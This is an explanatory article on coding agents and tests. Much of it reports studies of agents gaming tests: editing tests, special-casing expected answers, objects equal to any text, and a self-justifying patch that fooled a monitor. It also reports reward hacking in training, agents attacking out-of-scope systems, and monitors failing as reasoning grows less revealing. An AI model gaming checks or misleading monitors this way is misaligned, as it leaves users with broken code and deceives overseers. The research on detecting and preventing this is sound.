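The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. When one test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls so it could give a different answer the second time. If nobody notices, code like this stays in the project and confuses whoever works on it next.

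### Cheating by newer models

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. Developers also publish safety tests of new models in system cards, and *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's results on a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

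OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a broader measure of misbehaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of Codex and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would continue them. An automated monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with Sol. Reward hacking was among the categories that declined, but the totals also include problems such as deception and hidden uncertainty, so they aren't rates of cheating on tests. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible evaluation more often than Sol's (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), which may have made its behaviour look better than it would be in normal use.

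OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible security task would attack systems outside the permitted target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This suggests that training can teach a model to respect limits when a task looks impossible, but it doesn't show how often Astra would special-case a unit test.

### Preventing and catching cheating

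Zhong and colleagues used their impossible tasks to compare countermeasures. Two of them changed only the agent's instructions:

| Countermeasure | Tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
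| Option to report a faulty task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The stricter prompt tells the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description. It worked very well for GPT-5 on puzzles but much less well on real projects.

There, it helped more to let the agent submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the session. Without this option, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and had to try again, up to ten times. The option sharply reduced cheating by the two OpenAI models, though they did slightly worse on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

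Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This was especially effective against Opus 4.1, which usually cheated that way. But an agent can still read the expected answers and write code that special-cases them.

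Telling a model to ignore visible tests is a poor substitute for hiding them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five fairly small models on 148 difficult programming tasks. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% on the first attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, including in runs where the prompt forbade using the tests. Reading a test to understand a task is often legitimate, but in those runs the models did it against instructions.

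A monitor, usually another language model, can look for cheating in the record of an agent's work. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case a monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django's MySQL database code from using outdated option names, but a test had been altered to require an outdated name. The model gave the old names priority and justified this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the change did the opposite of what the task required.

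Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. A monitor can still inspect the agent's actions, but a deliberate trick in the code may look like an ordinary mistake.

### How misleading results affect training

A wrong grade makes a benchmark score misleading, and during training it also changes how the model writes code. Under GRPO, an attempt that special-cases the test gets the same positive advantage as a genuine solution. If a correct patch fails because its function name differs from the one in the tests, training makes that patch less likely.

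If a training set's tests were as unreliable as Datacurve found SWE-bench Pro's to be, and half of 100 attempts were correct, about 38 correct attempts and 4 wrong ones would pass. The other 12 correct attempts would fail. Roughly one in ten passing attempts would be wrong, and one in five failing attempts would be correct.

Tasks with tests so unfair that no genuine attempt can pass are especially risky because they can encourage cheating the most. If one of eight attempts cheats and passes while the rest fail, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size with an all-or-nothing reward.

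Faulty tests may also teach models less obvious bad habits. Overly strict tests reward guessing how the original programmer wrote the fix, and weak tests reward patches that handle only the obvious cases. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that their new tests had rejected, they found logic errors in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow solutions, which is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with weak and strong tests. They also propose using their strengthened tests as a training reward, but they haven't tried it yet.

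Some shortcuts may still produce working code. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove features from working projects. The model then had to rebuild each feature and was rewarded for passing the project's tests. In one project, the model found a leftover cache file in which a Python type checker had stored information about the old code. It worked out the file's format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another case, the model decompiled Java bytecode, the form of a program that the computer runs, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

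Better tests wouldn't have caught either shortcut, since the rebuilt feature could be correct. The model was rewarded for searching for leftovers, when the task was meant to teach it to work out the code itself. Cursor discovered both cases with monitoring agents, but doesn't say how many others the agents may have missed.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. Artificial Analysis, an analysis company, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anyone who builds a training task or a benchmark therefore has to hide the tests and also remove old caches, compiled files and later versions of the code.

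The effects of cheating in training can spread beyond code. In experiments with real training environments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Preventing the cheating was one of the remedies that worked.

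## Tests supplied by people, from single functions to whole projects

Visible tests make cheating easier, but they can also help a model do the task properly. A test states a requirement more exactly than prose usually does. If the shop's owner asks for "free delivery over 50", a programmer can't be sure whether an order of exactly 50 qualifies, but the test `total([50]) == 50` shows that it does. Running the test can also produce a message such as "expected 50, got 55", which shows the model that its code is wrong and suggests that the delivery charge is the cause.

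In some experiments, the model can read the tests but can't run them, so the results measure only the benefit of reading them. In others, an agent can run the tests repeatedly and repair its code after each failure.

### Reading the tests for a single function

*Test-Driven Development for Code Generation* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) reports one of the early studies, run mainly with GPT-4 Turbo on short Python problems. The model first worked from the description alone. If its program failed, it tried again with a few tests in the prompt. If that failed too, it got up to five rounds of advice based on the failures, though the advice tended to repeat itself after three or four. The researchers checked each program against many more tests that the model never saw. Including tests consistently raised the success rate. Some of the gain may have come from having another try, since the model was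 given tests only for problems it had already failed.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whose models used tests that the prompt had told them to ignore, compared the conditions more directly. Each of their 148 tasks came with between five and six tests on average. The models saw none of them, about half or all, and in some runs the prompt forbade using them. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, seen or unseen. These are the success rates on the first attempt:

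| Tests in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder 8B | Ministral 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Half | 41.2% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| Half, use forbidden | 40.5% | 39.9% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| All | 50.7% | 54.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| All, use forbidden | 50.0% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 52.4% |

Every model did better in one attempt with all the tests than in five attempts without them. Extra attempts can make up for an unlucky one, but they can't supply information missing from the description.

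One task is to write a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without seeing the tests, every model wrote a program that expected an ordinary file path. The tests use addresses that begin with `file://`, and the models that saw them switched to that form. The switch partly reflects a better understanding of the task, because the description was ambiguous. But the new programs handled only the `file://` form, so they might fail for a user who typed an ordinary path.

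The runs in which models saw half the tests give a rough idea of how much of the gain came from understanding. They produced about three-fifths of the gain from showing all the tests, and their programs also had to pass the tests the models hadn't seen, so the models can't have succeeded just by copying the visible answers. However, a program that already handled the unseen cases could have succeeded by fitting one visible test, and unseen tests for the same task often share the visible tests' conventions. A separate score for the unseen tests would give a better estimate, but the study doesn't report one.

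Seeing the tests also caused some new errors. Out of 854 individual tests, the models passed 213 to 230 that they had failed without seeing the tests, and failed 32 to 49 that they had passed. In one task, a program has to raise an error if its data on countries is missing. OpenCoder did this correctly when it saw half the tests. When it saw the full set, which included a test with an empty collection of countries, it wrote code that replaced missing data with an empty collection, so the program never raised the error.

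There is also some evidence that visible tests affect how models structure code. For one task, Phi-4 divided its program into four helper functions when it had no tests, but used at most one when it had them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues saw this in several tasks and call it "quick and dirty programming". However, they inspected only a little over 30 tasks by hand, and chose ones where the code had changed a lot. Average program length changed by between −2% and +10% when the models saw all the tests. A short program doesn't always need four helper functions, so these results are a reason to check structure separately, but not strong evidence that tests make code sloppier.

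*Tests as Prompt* (2025), a wider comparison, tested 18 models on similar tasks. It concluded that the models most needed to improve at following instructions and learning from the prompt, and that they had particular trouble with long instructions written as code.

### Running the tests on existing projects

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the tests that SWE-bench normally hides, and divides the work between several agents. One reads the project and proposes a patch, but can't edit files or run commands. The system then runs the tests and starts a separate agent for each failure. Each of these agents steps through the code with a debugger and writes a report on the cause. The first agent receives the earlier patches and the reports, and proposes another patch. The cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

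With GPT-5, TDFlow passed the tests on 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, at about $1 per task. Without the debugging agents, it passed 87.2%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, TDFlow and four other systems received the same tests and used the same model, GPT-4.1. TDFlow passed 88.8%, and the best of the others passed 61.0%.

The 94.3% score isn't comparable with ordinary scores, because the agents could see the tests that graded them. An agent that sees a test import a function called `get_annotation`, for instance, knows what to name the function. The system also couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks, and counting those as failures would lower the score to about 86%. Three engineers who inspected the patches found only seven cases of cheating across the two benchmarks, but a wrong patch can also pass weak tests without cheating.

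The result shows that agents can usually satisfy a precise set of tests, even in a large project. When TDFlow had to write its own tests, it resolved only 68.0% of the tasks.

### A controlled comparison on web applications

A web application is harder to test than a function because someone, or some program, has to open it in a browser and use it. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, built a system called TDDev to do this. It works in three stages:

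1. A language model turns the user's request into tests, each with a list of steps and an expected result on the page. The user reviews them before any coding starts.
2. After the coding agent has built the application, a testing agent opens it in a browser and carries out the steps.
3. If a test fails, the system writes a report for the coding agent. A report might explain that the login page had fields for an email address and a password, but no button to submit them.

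For their experiment, Liang and colleagues used tests that people had written for the benchmark WebGen-Bench, as a stand-in for tests that a user had reviewed. They picked 20 applications at random and compared four ways of working. In the baseline, the agent received the request and the tests but had no browser tools and no chance to repair the finished application. The other three used TDDev:

- **One feature at a time:** the agent builds a feature, and the system runs its test along with every test that has already passed. The agent gets up to five rounds to repair any failures before it moves on.
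- **Whole project:** the agent builds everything first. The system then runs all the tests and returns the failures, again for up to five rounds.
- **Agent decides:** the agent has the testing tools and chooses when to use them.

Because the baseline agent could read the tests too, the differences come from running them and getting feedback. The scores below are the average share of tests passed, with half credit for a partial pass:

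| Coding model, agent and tester | Baseline | One feature at a time | Whole project | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal agent | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3, minimal agent | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenCode agent | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5, minimal agent, Qwen3.5 as tester | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5, minimal agent, Sonnet 4.6 as tester | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

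With Sonnet and MiniMax-M3, every form of feedback improved the results, by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. With Qwen3.5 as both coder and tester, two of the three forms of feedback made the results slightly worse. Qwen3.5 had the same tests but often carried them out incorrectly. It would try to click a button in a way that couldn't work, then report that the application was broken. In one case the same mistake used up all five rounds. When Sonnet tested Qwen3.5's code instead, the share of test runs reported as failures fell from 56.2% to 21.3%, and the scores rose above the baseline with all three forms of feedback. With only 20 applications, two of those three gains could be due to chance.

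A good test is therefore not enough if the program that runs it gives unreliable results. Repairs can also cause damage. In the whole-project runs with MiniMax-M3 and the minimal agent, the score dropped from one round to the next in 14 of the 20 applications, often because a repair to shared navigation or data handling broke something else. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the best version instead of the last one. Testing the whole project at once was still usually the most efficient choice. With Sonnet, it achieved about two-thirds of the largest gain using well under half the extra tokens.

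The final scores come from the same human-written tests that guided the repairs, and Sonnet judged all the final applications, including those it had tested during development. The gains may therefore be smaller on behaviour that the tests don't cover. The study didn't measure the quality of the code.

Liang and colleagues also had three developers build applications with a web-building tool, with and without TDDev. Without it, they spent an average of 4.7 minutes of a 15.2-minute session checking the result and writing further instructions. With it, sessions took 18.7 minutes, but the developers did nothing after they had reviewed the tests. The comparison leaves out the time they spent on that review, which the method still requires.

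### A C compiler and an HTML parser

The most ambitious examples rely on test suites that already existed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust code. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including one from GCC, a long-established C compiler. It can also compile a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

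Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests and the way they reported results. Long output would have filled the agents' context windows, so the test program printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file. It also had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent left alone would spend hours running them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, which made a newly broken test easy to notice, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered the whole suite.

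While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a source of correct answers. The test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed to work, the problem was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed down which ones. Each agent could then fix a different bug, and nobody had to write a new test for each file.

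Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which automatically tests each proposed change, with stricter rules to block changes that broke existing code. Even so, he couldn't fully fix several limitations, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing code. The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which produce the final runnable file, were still buggy. Its programs also ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off.

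Carlini had also assigned some agents to keep the code tidy. One merged duplicated code, and another criticised the overall design and restructured it. He judges the resulting code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviews the published code in *The Claude C Compiler* and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Several of its design choices seem aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expects it to work poorly on programs unlike those in its test suites. He adds that the model had clearly trained on the code of existing compilers.

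Emil Stenström's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* describes a smaller project that shows more clearly what a test suite can miss. He used agents to build an HTML parser, the part of a browser that turns a web page's code into a structure the browser can display. Badly written pages, such as those that close tags in the wrong order, cause much of the difficulty. A public collection, html5lib-tests, specifies the correct result for more than 8,500 such cases, and the finished parser passes all of them.

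The whole project took Stenström a couple of months of spare time. The first version passed under 1% of the tests. After the agents had spent a long time raising that to 100%, he measured the parser's speed and found it was three times slower than an existing Python parser already known for being slow. He eventually discarded all the code and had the agents start again, following the design of a fast parser written in Rust. The new version also went from under 1% to 100%, but it needed further work before it was fast enough. Both times, the tests helped the agents produce correct results but did not detect that the parser was too slow.

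To shorten the code, Stenström then measured which lines the tests ran and told the agent to delete the rest, reasoning that the tests covered everything important. One large part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453 and became faster. Few projects could safely do this. If the shop had untested code for refunds, for example, the agent would delete it. Even here, Stenström worried that he had removed too much, so he had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates many strange inputs to provoke crashes. The fuzzer found several crashes. The agent fixed each one and added a test for it, and the parser then handled three million generated pages without crashing.

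He also reviewed the code as it came in and corrected poor design decisions. Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, compares this to the role of a lead architect. The code's tidiness therefore depended partly on a person's judgement.

Once a good version existed, further ones were much quicker to make. According to *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*, Willison had GPT-5.2 translate the parser into JavaScript in 4.5 hours. The Swift version went from passing 0% of the same tests to passing 100%, although fuzzing again found crashes. Willison (2025) reproduces speed figures in *swift-justhtml* that show the Python version taking about four times as long as the JavaScript one, even though both pass the full suite.

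### Choosing which tests to run

The compiler and the web applications both had regressions. Running the full test suite after every change would catch any regression that the tests cover, but on a large project this can take hours or longer. An agent that runs only the tests next to the file it edited may miss regressions elsewhere.

Many systems let the language model choose which existing tests a patch must pass. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such system, Agentless. It records which tests pass before the change, asks the model which of them relate to the edited code, and rejects any patch that breaks one of those. A regression can get through if the model leaves out a relevant test, and the system may reject a correct patch if the model includes an irrelevant one.

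Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, make the choice by analysing the code. Their tool reads a Python project and records which functions call each other, which files use each other and which tests belong to which code. When a file changes, it scores the tests by how closely they are connected to the change:

```text
score = 0.7 × weight of the connection + 0.3 × confidence in it
```

| Connection between test and changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
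|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reaches it through one to three function calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

If an agent changes the shop's `total` function, a test of `total` scores 0.97. A test of `checkout`, which calls `total`, scores 0.66, so the agent would run that test too. The tool selects up to 50 tests by default and saves a record of which tests relate to which code in a text file. The agent's instructions are to fix the bug, look up the related tests in that file, run them and repair any failures.

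Alonso and colleagues tried this with a compressed 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also tried instructions to follow test-driven development without the file:

| | Standard prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
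| Patches that broke at least one test | 30% | 33% | 33% |

The paper presents this as a 70% reduction in regressions, most of which comes from two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy. With the standard prompt, the agent broke every regression test on those two tasks, accounting for 402 of the 562 failures. With the test file, it broke 12 tests on one of them and submitted no patch for the other. On the remaining tasks combined, it broke 160 tests with the standard prompt and 143 with the file. The share of patches that broke something didn't fall.

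The evidence that the TDD instructions cause harm is just as weak. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 failures, and on two of those the agent with the standard prompt had submitted no patch that could break anything. A second trial, with another small model and 25 tasks, had no regressions with or without the tool, although resolved issues rose from six to eight with it. The test file may occasionally prevent a severe regression, but these results don't show that it makes ordinary patches safer.

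Another method is to record which code each test runs. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for making existing projects faster, does this with pytest-testmon. After each of the agent's attempts, the system runs every test that the change could affect and returns the failures. This took 66% to 99% fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark and 47% to 98% fewer on another. The final patches were also correct more often than when the agent decided what to test. *PerfAgent* says this selection misses no regressions, but the survey calls the available methods for Python unsafe, meaning they can leave out a test that matters. A project could guard against this by running the selected tests after each edit and the full suite once before accepting the patch.

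### What most projects lack

The html5lib tests specify only an input and the correct result, so they work for a parser with any internal design. This let Stenström throw away all his code and keep the tests, and it let others reuse them in new languages. Willison mentions that developers had already used them to help build the Rust parser that Stenström's agents later followed. Most projects' unit tests call the project's own functions by name. They can catch mistakes in small changes, but many stop working when someone replaces the design, and a sloppy program often needs a new design.

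Both projects also had an existing reference for correct behavior. A long public specification defines how a browser should read even a badly broken page. For C, Carlini could use GCC as a reference, which gave him a check on thousands of Linux files that had no tests of their own. A company building something new has no such reference. It may have a short description and a few examples, and its staff may disagree about the rest. The shop, for example, still has only a handful of tests, and its owner hasn't decided whether an empty basket should cost 5 or nothing.

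## Tests written by the model and where their expected answers come from

A coding agent can write the tests that a project lacks, but it must also work out the expected answers. This is one reason TDFlow did much worse with its own tests than with human-written ones. If a model misunderstands a requirement, it can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the test will pass. How often this happens depends largely on whether the model takes the expected answers from the finished code, the task description or a more detailed set of rules.

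### How code and tests can share a mistake

Suppose the shop's card terminal sends each payment, in cents, as two bytes. A byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and the first byte counts units of 256, so the bytes 1 and 2 mean 1 × 256 + 2 = 258 cents. A model misreads the terminal's manual and reverses the bytes:

```python
def read_amount(data):
    return data[0] + 256 * data[1]   # should be 256 * data[0] + data[1]
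```

It then writes three tests:

```python
assert read_amount([1, 1]) == 257
assert read_amount([1, 2]) == 513
assert read_amount(write_amount(258)) == 258
```

All three tests pass despite the bug. The first test's expected answer is correct, but its input bytes are the same in either order, so the test can't detect that the code reverses them. The second test's input could expose the bug, but the model calculated the expected answer, 513, from the same misreading that caused it. The third test converts an amount to bytes and back, so it passes as long as `write_amount` also reverses the bytes. Only a value from a source other than the model, such as a payment recorded from the real terminal, would reveal the bug.

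*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, along with the compiler and other tools that build it. The tools mishandled a multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong positions in arrays. Because programs used the same wrong positions for writing and reading, the errors cancelled out until a program had to read an array that Linux had written and couldn't open its input file. Of the 113 bugs in the system, 45 produced no error message, so a test that only checked for crashes would have missed them.

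An agent can also write a test that hardly checks the answer. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, the agent added no check or only a weak one, such as checking that a result exists. Some of those files may already have contained better checks. Among newly created files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

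### Writing tests before or after the code

Programmers often ask an agent for a feature and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how well such tests find bugs. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three benchmarks of Python problems. For each task, the researchers considered only programs that ran but gave wrong answers and failed at most half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the one with the fewest failures. A generated test detected the bug if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

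The models detected about 14% of the bugs when they wrote tests after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when they wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

Showing a model both the description and the code was almost as bad as showing it the code alone, with a difference of 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap, although both led to more tests. Test coverage didn't explain the gap either, since most test suites ran over 95% of the lines. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the bug less frequently than the others but detected it more. So the models that had seen the code often tested an input that triggered the bug but gave the wrong expected answer.

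Other studies found the same effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which a faulty comparison returned false for two objects because they stored their text in different types. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that expected false. Beck's warning about pasting a program's output into a test applies here, even if the model never runs the program.

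The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues varies whether the model can see the code, though they present the result as being about whether the code or the tests are written first. A programmer could therefore write the code first and still ask for tests in a new conversation that doesn't include it. A separate agent could also write the tests, as in AgentCoder, a system mentioned in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). But hiding the code doesn't help if the second agent misreads the description in the same way as the first. Even without the code, the models in the experiment missed three-quarters of the bugs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen bugs that were hard to find.

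### Taking expected answers from a specification

A short description of a function often doesn't include the expected answer that a test needs. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied the effect of also giving the model that writes the tests a specification of about five rules for each function. One task is to write `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which keeps a number within a range. The description doesn't cover the case where `lo` is greater than `hi`, and models typically ignore it. One of the rules requires the function to raise an error in that case.

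For each task, a coding model wrote the function from the description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and the coding model could fix any failures. The final program counted as correct if it passed a broader set of human-written tests that were hidden from every model.

The comparison in the headline result is between two prompts for the tester that differ in one line. One gave it the rules and asked for one test per rule. The other, the baseline, gave it only the description but told it to include invalid inputs, error conditions and edge cases. Both asked for the same number of tests. The first experiment used 48 programs for eight tasks, 30 of them faulty, and also tried several other prompts:

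| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| Description, and a request to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 | – |
| Description, and a request to test edge cases (baseline) | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Description and rules in one paragraph | 27 of 30 | – |
| Description and rules as a list, one test each | 30 of 30 | 100% |

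The tester caught 27 faulty programs with the rules in a paragraph, 18 in the baseline, and only 2 with a plan but no rules. The content of the rules therefore mattered far more than a methodical approach, but the baseline is the better comparison for deciding whether to write the rules down.

Haeri and Ghelichi then added a third coding model and allowed the baseline a second round of repairs. 100% of the final programs were correct with the rules and 62% with the baseline, a gain of 38 points, for each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The gain was similar on four new tasks, but only 61% of programs were correct with the rules. For example, the tester turned the rule that a size must be at least 1 into a test with size 0, which missed a bug that appeared only with size −1.

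The rules also kept the code from influencing the tests. With the rules, the tester caught all 24 faulty programs even when it saw their code. With the baseline prompt, it had caught 7 without seeing the code and none after seeing it.

#### False fails

Tests based on the rules were also less likely to reject correct programs. On three functions with trickier behaviour, the baseline tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks, and the rule-based tests never did. One of these functions turns a number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. The baseline tester expected an error for column 0, while the researchers' own solution returned an empty string. The description covers only positive numbers, so an error was a reasonable guess, and it was counted as wrong because the researchers had made a different choice.

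A comparison with existing software is more convincing. Models rewrote eight functions from Python's standard library without being told which ones they were, and the researchers compared the results with the real functions. The baseline tests rejected correct code in 68% of checks, and the rule-based tests in 0%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) found a similar pattern in 100 invalid tests from other tasks, where the most common fault (28%) was requiring behaviour nobody had asked for.

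#### Limits of the result

The coding model received the rules only indirectly, through failed tests, so some of the gain may come from giving it requirements it could not have inferred. The experiments don't include a comparison with putting the rules in its prompt, which would take less compute and might prevent many of the bugs.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the set-up. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test-writing step through a different company's interface, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 faulty programs with the baseline prompt. Opus 4.8 caught half of them with that prompt and all of them with the rules. The rules did not help on HumanEval+, a benchmark whose descriptions are already detailed, where the testers caught 13 of 22 faulty programs with the rules and 14 without. The main evidence comes from 18 small tasks written for the study, with descriptions that left out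 edge cases. The rules did better than the baseline prompt on nine of these tasks and made no difference on the rest.

#### Whether a model can write the rules

If a model could derive the rules from the description, nobody would have to write them. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet 4.6 to derive them. With a plain request, it mostly restated the description. For `clamp`, it added a harmless rule about equal limits and left out the one about reversed limits. A narrow list of rules can be worse than none. Tests based on the model's rules caught 47% of the faulty programs, while the same tester caught all of them in this set-up when it was given no rules and asked to test edge cases.

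When the request emphasised errors and edge cases, the tests based on the derived rules caught every faulty program. But the model also invented requirements, such as that a Roman numeral reader must reject lower-case letters, and the tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks. The model could not determine what the task's author wanted in each unusual case it listed.

### Revising the code and the tests together

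If a test's expected answer is wrong, an agent that may change only the code will either fail or spoil a correct program. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, therefore let the agent change both. Its task is to fill in a missing function in an existing project, as follows:

1. The agent reads the relevant files and writes tests for the function.
2. It writes the function, and the system runs the tests.
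3. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is wrong and revises either or both. If all the tests pass, the system asks it to consider whether they cover enough.
4. The system runs the tests again. The cycle continues until the agent declares the task finished or has used ten rounds.

The agent never sees the project's own tests, which determine the final result.

The researchers first tested whether thinking about tests before coding helps on its own. They prompted each model to work out a few test cases by hand and then write the program, without running any code. On 224 programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini solved 70.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 67.9% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model 44.9%. Removing the request for tests lowered these figures by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

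The full system made a bigger difference on RepoEval, a set of 455 functions from eight Python projects. The table compares it with mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent, and with reduced versions of the system:

| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| No tests, one attempt | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| No tests, repeated review of the code | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
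| Tests first, one attempt | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, only the code may change | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Full TDD-Agent | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first improved results by 1.5 to 2.9 points in a single attempt. Letting the agent revise its tests as well as its code added 1.9 to 11.2 points over freezing the tests. A model's first tests can do more harm than good if it can't revise them. With GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, an agent with frozen tests did worse than one that had no tests and just reread its code.

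The comparison with mini-SWE-agent is less informative. With GPT-5-mini, the version that had no tests and made one attempt already beat that agent by 7 points, so part of the full system's lead must come from its other tools and instructions.

#### The risk in revisable tests

An agent that is allowed to change its tests can also get rid of a failure by changing the expected answer to match the faulty result. In the card terminal example, if a correct test failed because the program returned 513, the agent could change the 258 in the test to 513. Haeri and Ghelichi tried a system that repairs code and tests together, as does AlphaCodium, the earlier system it was modelled on. It got 72% of programs right, the same as their baseline with the same model, and they note that such a system can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code.

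In TDD-Agent, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or gave up a valid test to accommodate wrong code, in only 3.0% to 8.1% of the failed tasks, depending on the model. Much more often, the final code passed all of the agent's own tests but failed the project's. In some of these cases, the agent's tests were too weak, and a correct function would have passed them too. In others, a correct function would have failed because the tests' expected answers were wrong. The agent's instructions to focus on normal usage instead of obscure edge cases may have contributed to the weak tests.

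Revising the tests helps when the test results reveal an inconsistency. If the agent misread the task from the start, its code and tests agree with each other, and more rounds give it little reason to doubt either.

### Checking many tests and programs against each other

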